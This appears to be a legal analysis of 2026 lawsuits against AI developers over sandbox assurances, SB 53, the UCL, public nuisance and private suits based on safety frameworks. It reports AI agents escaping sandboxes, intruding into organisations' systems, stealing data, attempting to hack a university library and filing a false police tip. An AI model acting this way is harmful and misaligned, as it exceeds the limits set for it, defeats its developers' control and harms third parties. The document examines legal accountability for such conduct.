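Unlike SB 53, the UCL has no good-faith exception. Suppose OpenAI's head of security told the public that the sandboxes were secure because two outside firms had tested them and found no way out, but both firms had missed a flaw. SB 53's exception would probably protect the statement. A court could still find it likely to deceive under the UCL, although her honesty should reduce the penalty.

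OpenAI might argue that the legislature meant to protect honest statements like this one, and that the state cannot avoid the exception by suing under another law. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that another law clearly permits. But OpenAI's argument should fail because the exception only makes SB 53's own ban inapplicable, without making the statement lawful for all purposes, and SB 53 expressly preserves other remedies.

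A related objection to the unfair practices claim is more serious. SB 53 left out the duty of reasonable care that was in SB 1047. Bonta's claim that OpenAI developed models without safeguards that matched the risk requires a court to make much the same judgment. OpenAI can argue that the state's lawmakers decided against giving judges this task. Bonta can answer that SB 1047 would have added new duties, and that its failure did not repeal older ones. He told reporters that the rule was the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann). Courts usually hesitate to infer much from a bill that did not become law, so Bonta has the stronger argument. The court will still have to decide what safeguards are adequate without an agreed standard.

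SB 53 can carry the larger penalty when there are few violations, since the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation equals the maximum for 400 UCL violations. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the UCL maximum would be only $200,000. The total could be much larger if it counted the people or businesses who received a misleading assurance, as the court counted brochures in the Ethicon case. According to the California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Hyundai*, an unrelated case, the UCL penalty is mandatory once a court finds a violation. The judge decides the amount.

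The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. The amount could exceed the penalties, but it would be very hard to calculate because OpenAI does not sell its experiments. The state would have to show how much the company earned or saved by testing its models unsafely.

### Testing as a public nuisance

The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement or a broken promise, so it would survive even if the judge found all of OpenAI's assurances true. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that is harmful to health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to Vinyas, the state argues that the agents' intrusions obstructed the use of property and that unsafe testing puts Californians with internet-connected devices at risk. Barmann reports that the state also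 fears agents could interfere with power grids and hospitals.

The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is a traditional reason for nuisance law, which makes a factory pay to control its smoke so that its neighbours don't have to pay to seal their windows.

California's courts have applied public nuisance law broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that paint manufacturers were liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Other states have applied it more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it did not think nuisance law covered the marketing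 of a lawful product.

OpenAI's testing resembles a traditional nuisance more closely than paint or painkillers do. OpenAI runs the tests itself and can change them, so a judge would know whom to order to make changes. Courts have also long treated storing explosives near homes as a nuisance before anything explodes, which helps California argue that it can act to prevent a worse attack. OpenAI's best argument is that the harm is too limited in scale. The known victims are organisations, some abroad, and the state has to show more than a general fear that any connected device might be next.

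An order to end the nuisance would also be difficult to write. The judge could tell OpenAI to keep agents off the internet during certain tests, but the right precautions may change within months. A broader order to "use adequate safeguards" would be as hard to enforce as a vague framework. Vinyas calls the orders California wants "somewhat underspecified", which seems fair.

### Why the state may have left SB 53 out

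The reasons below are inferences from the laws and the facts of the case.

The remedy is probably the most important part of the case. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models, but SB 53 allows only penalties. A $3 million fine would not trouble OpenAI, whereas an order restricting its experiments could affect every model it develops.

The facts also fit SB 53 awkwardly. The state had already said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. To use the other grounds, it would have to prove that the experimental models were frontier models and that OpenAI's assurances concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI would reply that the data theft in these incidents caused far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The state could answer that catastrophic risk expressly includes models evading control, and that a claim about sandboxes is a claim about managing that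 risk. The state might well win this argument, but it would not need to make it under the UCL.

The loose wording that complicates the Midas Project's September complaint would also complicate a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. The state would also need internal records to show what OpenAI had failed to do, and it accuses the company of withholding those records.

Timing may also have mattered, because many of OpenAI's assurances are older than SB 53, which applies only to conduct since January 1, 2026. The UCL allows the state to sue over conduct in the previous four years. Congress is also less likely to pre-empt the UCL than SB 53.

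None of this explains why Bonta did not plead both laws, since UCL penalties normally add to those under other statutes. He may have wanted to avoid giving OpenAI an opportunity to challenge SB 53 under the First Amendment in a case with difficult facts for the state. He may also be keeping an SB 53 case in reserve until he has the records. Waiting is risky, however, because if this lawsuit reaches judgment without an SB 53 claim, OpenAI could argue that the state has already had its one chance to sue over the same wrong.

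Despite Bonta's choice, SB 53 would still be the simpler law to use against the developer that skipped its promised biological weapons test.

### Florida and other states

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and without a frontier AI law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says the state accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while the product encouraged self-harm and violence and collected children's data without real parental oversight. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum under the UCL.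 It also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, whereas SB 53 penalises only the developer. Most of these claims would be outside SB 53 because harm to individual users is not catastrophic risk. Florida will find it easier than California to identify people affected by the assurances, since ChatGPT's users and their parents had a direct reason to care whether it was safe.

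Eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, announced lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states filed separately but had coordinated, using the same lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints. A coalition of attorneys general has also demanded more openness from OpenAI about the July breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

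According to Vinyas, most of the other lawsuits use the agents' attacks mainly to argue that OpenAI hid a danger from ChatGPT's customers, whereas California's focuses on the organisations whose systems the agents entered and on the public at large. Some states also ask for more specific orders, such as requiring OpenAI to disclose incidents or to stop developing new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards. Those orders would be easier to enforce than the ones California seeks, though a judge would probably be more reluctant to halt development than to require disclosure.

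### The next steps in court

As of December 5, 2026, California's case was less than three weeks old, and no court had ruled on whether its claims are sound. Civil defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint. OpenAI will probably begin by arguing that the state has no legal claim even if every allegation is true. The judge would then have to consider whether unsafe testing can be a public nuisance and whether the assurances were specific enough to deceive anyone.

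A final judgment could take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models at issue long before then. One reader of Vinyas's post doubted that the lawsuit could have any effect in time unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until trial. California courts make this order somewhat easier for the government to get than for private plaintiffs. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a law expressly allows an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The UCL expressly allows injunctions, but the state would need good evidence of how OpenAI tests its models now to show that it will probably win. The company's August changes have made the July attack less useful as evidence of this.

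## Private lawsuits built on published frameworks

Bonta could have sued OpenAI under SB 53, but private plaintiffs cannot, because the law's penalty section allows a suit for its fines to be "brought only by the Attorney General". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the RAISE Act, also creates no right for private parties to sue over a breach of the statute.

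Like SB 53, the RAISE Act leaves other legal duties and remedies intact. It also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for "any alleged harm, injury or damage" from a catastrophic risk. Because the state can collect a penalty without proving harm, that provision would have little use unless lawmakers expected injured people to sue under other laws.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

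On November 12, 2026, four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits filed a UCL suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

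EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two court orders the nonprofits want. One would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

The suit attacks five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

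- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

A company could do all of these without breaking its framework or lying about it. The complaint's title cites only the UCL, and no press account of the suit mentions SB 53 or a broken framework. So SB 53 is probably not a basis for the case, though the complaint is long and may cite it in passing.

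In their introduction, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies rely on published warnings rather than commitments. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also quote a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. They agree with such predictions, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

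The nonprofits' case is almost the reverse of a false-statement case. An attorney general enforcing SB 53's ban on false statements would try to prove that a company had understated a risk, while the nonprofits need the companies' most pessimistic statements to be true. Their approach also penalises candour, because a developer that had never discussed catastrophe would have given them less to quote.

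The companies will probably cite their frameworks anyway, to answer the plaintiffs' claim that they have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. The plaintiffs could then point to the incidents in the complaint, which include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The complaint's introduction attributes the incidents it names to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the case looks weaker against the other three developers.

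The freeze may be the hardest part to win. California judges can decline to issue UCL orders that would require them to manage a complex policy area. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a court refused to oversee nursing home staffing levels because a state agency was better placed to do it. Deciding whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one would be at least as technical. However, no agency is currently responsible for limiting AI capabilities, so if a judge abstained, no one else would decide the question.

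In September, Florida made a narrower request in its own suit, asking the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI responded to Florida that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In the nonprofits' case, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had replied in court by November 13.

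### How the UCL borrows another law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits "unlawful" business practices without listing them. A plaintiff sues under the UCL, which provides the right to sue and the remedy, and must show that the business broke some other law. Lawyers call this borrowing. A successful private plaintiff can get an injunction and restitution, which returns money that the business took from them. They cannot get damages, and only public prosecutors can collect the UCL's civil penalties.

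A plaintiff suing over the skipped biological weapons test would borrow SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework. The developer would respond that the legislature authorized only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. California's Supreme Court ruled on two versions of that argument on the same day in August 2013 and reached different results.

In *Rose v. Bank of America*, customers sued under the UCL, accusing the bank of breaking the federal Truth in Savings Act, which requires banks to disclose account fees. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under the act itself, and the bank argued that the customers were using state law to revive that right. The court disagreed because Congress had left consistent state laws in force, and because a UCL plaintiff enforces California's own rule against unlawful competition, not the borrowed statute.

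In *Zhang v. Superior Court*, a property owner accused her insurer of advertising that it would pay claims promptly when it had no intention of paying their true value. The insurer pointed out that such conduct fell under the Unfair Insurance Practices Act. The California Supreme Court had held in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988) that private people could not sue under that act, partly because it feared many suits that would raise the cost of insurance. In *Zhang*, the court confirmed that they could not avoid that decision by basing a claim under another law on a violation of the act. Zhang could still sue, however, because false advertising was unlawful whether or not the insurance act also prohibited it.

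| | Truth in Savings Act (*Rose*) | Unfair Insurance Practices Act (*Zhang*) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits under the act itself | Allowed, then repealed | None, by court decision | None, except for whistleblowers |
| Other laws | Consistent state laws stay in force | Fraud and bad faith claims survive | Other duties and remedies survive |
| Can a private UCL plaintiff borrow it? | Yes | No, but the same conduct may break another law | Undecided |

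### Does "only by the Attorney General" prevent borrowing?

The developer's first argument rests on the word "only" in SB 53's enforcement provision. The legislature gave whistleblowers a right to sue in another chapter of the same act, so it knew how to create one and did not do so here. A nonprofit that used California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to borrow SB 53's duty to comply could also seek an injunction, which even the attorney general cannot get under the act. It is hard to believe that the legislature intended this after cutting so much from SB 1047 to win support. A developer could also cite *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), in which the court would not let shoppers use the UCL to challenge sales tax on takeaway coffee, because the tax code had its own procedure for such disputes.

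The plaintiff would argue that "only" restricts suits to recover "a civil penalty described in this section", which a private UCL plaintiff cannot seek. The clause preserving other remedies resembles the one that mattered in *Rose*. California's legislators have also expressly banned borrowing elsewhere. The state's Consumer Privacy Act provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law, and SB 53 contains no such sentence. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the court let a private group borrow a criminal law against selling cigarettes to children, although only prosecutors could enforce that law directly.

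The plaintiff has the better argument, mainly because of the privacy act. *Moradi-Shalal* dealt with a statute that was silent about private suits, and the court relied heavily on the harm such suits had already done. There is no comparable experience with SB 53. Still, a judge worried about hundreds of suits over the wording of frameworks could rely on the word "only" to bar them.

The question is easier for some other California AI laws. AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has no enforcement provision of its own. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), probably by the attorney general.

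Borrowing SB 53 as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) would help a plaintiff most when a company has failed to follow its own published framework, because general law does not usually require a company to follow its own published policies. It would add little to a claim over false statements, which the UCL already covers without SB 53's good-faith exception.

A court may rule on a similar question about nuisance in the nonprofits' suit. The groups argue that the five practices create a public nuisance, and they appear to be using nuisance as the borrowed law for their UCL claim. But California's Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. The companies can argue that the groups should not be able to use the UCL to avoid that limit.

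Private plaintiffs would have fewer options in New York. The state's main consumer law, section 349 of the General Business Law, prohibits deceptive practices but not unlawful ones in general. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), New York's highest court held that breaking another business statute, one enforced by the attorney general, was not enough by itself for a section 349 claim. A customer misled by a false system card could still sue if the deception injured her, but she would have no section 349 claim over a skipped test that nobody lied about.

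### Who has lost money?

Even if borrowing is allowed, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. California's voters added this requirement in 2004 with Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers were using the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to extract settlements from small businesses. Marc Kasky, who sued Nike over its factory claims before the change, didn't have to show any loss of his own.

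Customers can have standing to sue if they paid for something because of a false claim. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." had standing because they would not have bought the locks if they had known about the foreign parts. A hospital that chose an AI model because its system card falsely reported a full set of biological tests could make the same argument, but a subscriber who never opened the system card could not.

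Private lawsuits leave out some of the most serious breaches. If a developer skips a promised test on a model it uses only internally, the model has no customers, and perhaps nobody outside the company has lost anything. The attorney general can still seek a penalty, but private plaintiffs probably have no case until the model causes damage.

Nonprofits have a different route to standing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can have standing if it spends resources to counter unfair competition that threatens its existing mission, provided that the spending is separate from the lawsuit. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the AI case claim advancing AI forced them to redirect resources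 from activities they had already planned. The Aetna ruling explains why they make this claim.

The companies will challenge that claim. An organisation founded to campaign on AI may struggle to show that AI diverted it from other work. The groups must also connect their spending to each defendant's conduct. If they spent the money on a general campaign about AI, a judge may ask how much of it resulted from, say, Meta's actions. The groups are still better off in state court than in federal court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing there merely by spending money to oppose the government's decisions on it.

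### The framework as evidence of carelessness

A person injured by a model can sue for negligence without relying on the UCL. She must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. The company's own rules can help her prove that it failed to take reasonable care. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's safety rules for drivers, because an organisation's rules are evidence of how much care the work needs.

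A developer's own safety rules do not conclusively establish what reasonable care requires. The developer can argue that its framework went beyond reasonable care and that it should not face more liability than a rival that promised less. Jurors may accept this, but they will also have seen that the company itself described the test at issue as necessary before any release.

SB 53 could strengthen the claim. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that skips a promised test breaks the statute. Someone injured in a biological attack is plainly within the group that SB 53 is meant to protect. The presumption is not a separate right to sue, so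 SB 53's "brought only by the Attorney General" language would not obviously bar its use. The developer's best reply is that a statute triggers the presumption only if it sets a standard of conduct, and under SB 53 the developer sets the standard itself.

Proving causation would be much harder. The victim would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the company would then have held back the model or added effective safeguards, and that the attacker would not have succeeded with another company's model. The prosecutors in the Boeing case decided that they could not prove a similar chain of events to a jury.

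No private plaintiff appears to have used a catastrophic risk framework in a negligence case, because no attack of the kind these frameworks address has led to such a suit. The closest AI case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued the company in August 2025 for negligence and for selling a defective product. They relied partly on a different document, OpenAI's Model Spec, which is its published rules for how its models should behave. In an amended complaint, they alleged that the company had weakened its instructions on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

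Tech Justice Law Project's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) lists seven more product liability suits against OpenAI over psychological harm. Bernard and Hendrix counted five new private complaints against the company in one week of October 2026. Platkin, the lawyer in the nonprofits' case, also represents a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who blames ChatGPT for a severe psychiatric illness. His firm filed her suit in San Francisco on March 5 (Redmond, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, 2026). In her complaint, she accuses OpenAI of "waging a PR campaign to mislead the public" about safety, according to New Jersey Globe's *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*. All these suits concern harm to individual users, not catastrophic risk, so the companies' broader safety claims will probably matter more in them than any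 promised biological test.

### Investors who relied on a framework

Investors could sue a developer for falsely claiming to have followed its framework if a reasonable investor would have considered the truth important. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, they must also prove a guilty state of mind, reliance and a resulting loss. For a listed company, courts usually presume reliance because the market price reflects public information. Investors in a private company must prove that they knew of the claim and relied on it.

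SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder suit over its Security Statement, which the SEC later sued over without success. The settlement does not establish who was right. To get the money, the shareholders had to persuade a judge that their allegations deserved a trial, but they did not have to prove how often engineers had ignored the password rules.

Investors in a large developer could have trouble recovering money over a false safety statement, because they must trace a fall in the share price to the truth coming out. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so news that one of them had skipped a safety test might hardly affect its shares.

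A company about to list its shares takes on more risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, which the *Omnicare* investors used, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on November 10, 2026, two days before the nonprofits sued. If a developer describes its safety testing in a registration statement, a careless mistake there could cost it far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. The same mistake on its website would come under the anti-fraud rule, which requires proof of intent or recklessness.

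Frank warnings protect a company against lawsuits by its investors, as SolarWinds' warnings about hacking did. Anthropic's statement about uninsurable harm should help the company in the same way, even though the nonprofits quote that statement as an admission.

No investor appears to have sued over a safety framework. The closest AI cases concern exaggerated claims about what a product can do. Investors in Upstart, which uses an AI model to assess loan applicants, sued in 2022 after the model performed worse than they had expected in a weakening economy. A federal judge in Ohio let them sue over specific statements about the model's performance but dismissed the claims based on vaguer praise. The same distinction mattered in SolarWinds.

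### The framework as a contract term

A framework on a website is not usually a contract. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passengers' records to NASA despite a privacy policy on its website. When passengers sued, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim in 2004, because the policy was a general statement and the passengers did not claim to have read it before buying their tickets. A chatbot subscriber who sued over a framework would face the same objection, and the terms of service would probably also offer the product "as is" and limit the company's liability.

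No customer appears to have sued a developer for breach of contract over its failure to follow a safety framework. The closest AI case is Elon Musk's first suit against OpenAI, filed in February 2024. He argued that the company's founding promises, including one to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, amounted to a contract with him. OpenAI said no such agreement existed. Musk dropped the suit that June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August.

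A large customer could make a private lawsuit possible by writing the developer's framework into its purchase agreement. A bank might require its AI supplier to follow the supplier's published framework, report any departure from it, and let the bank cancel after a breach. The bank could then act without the attorney general and without proving that anyone lied. It would have to prove its loss to recover damages, but not to cancel.

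The agreement should name a particular version of the framework. If it refers only to "the supplier's current framework", the developer could delete the promised test and still comply with the contract.
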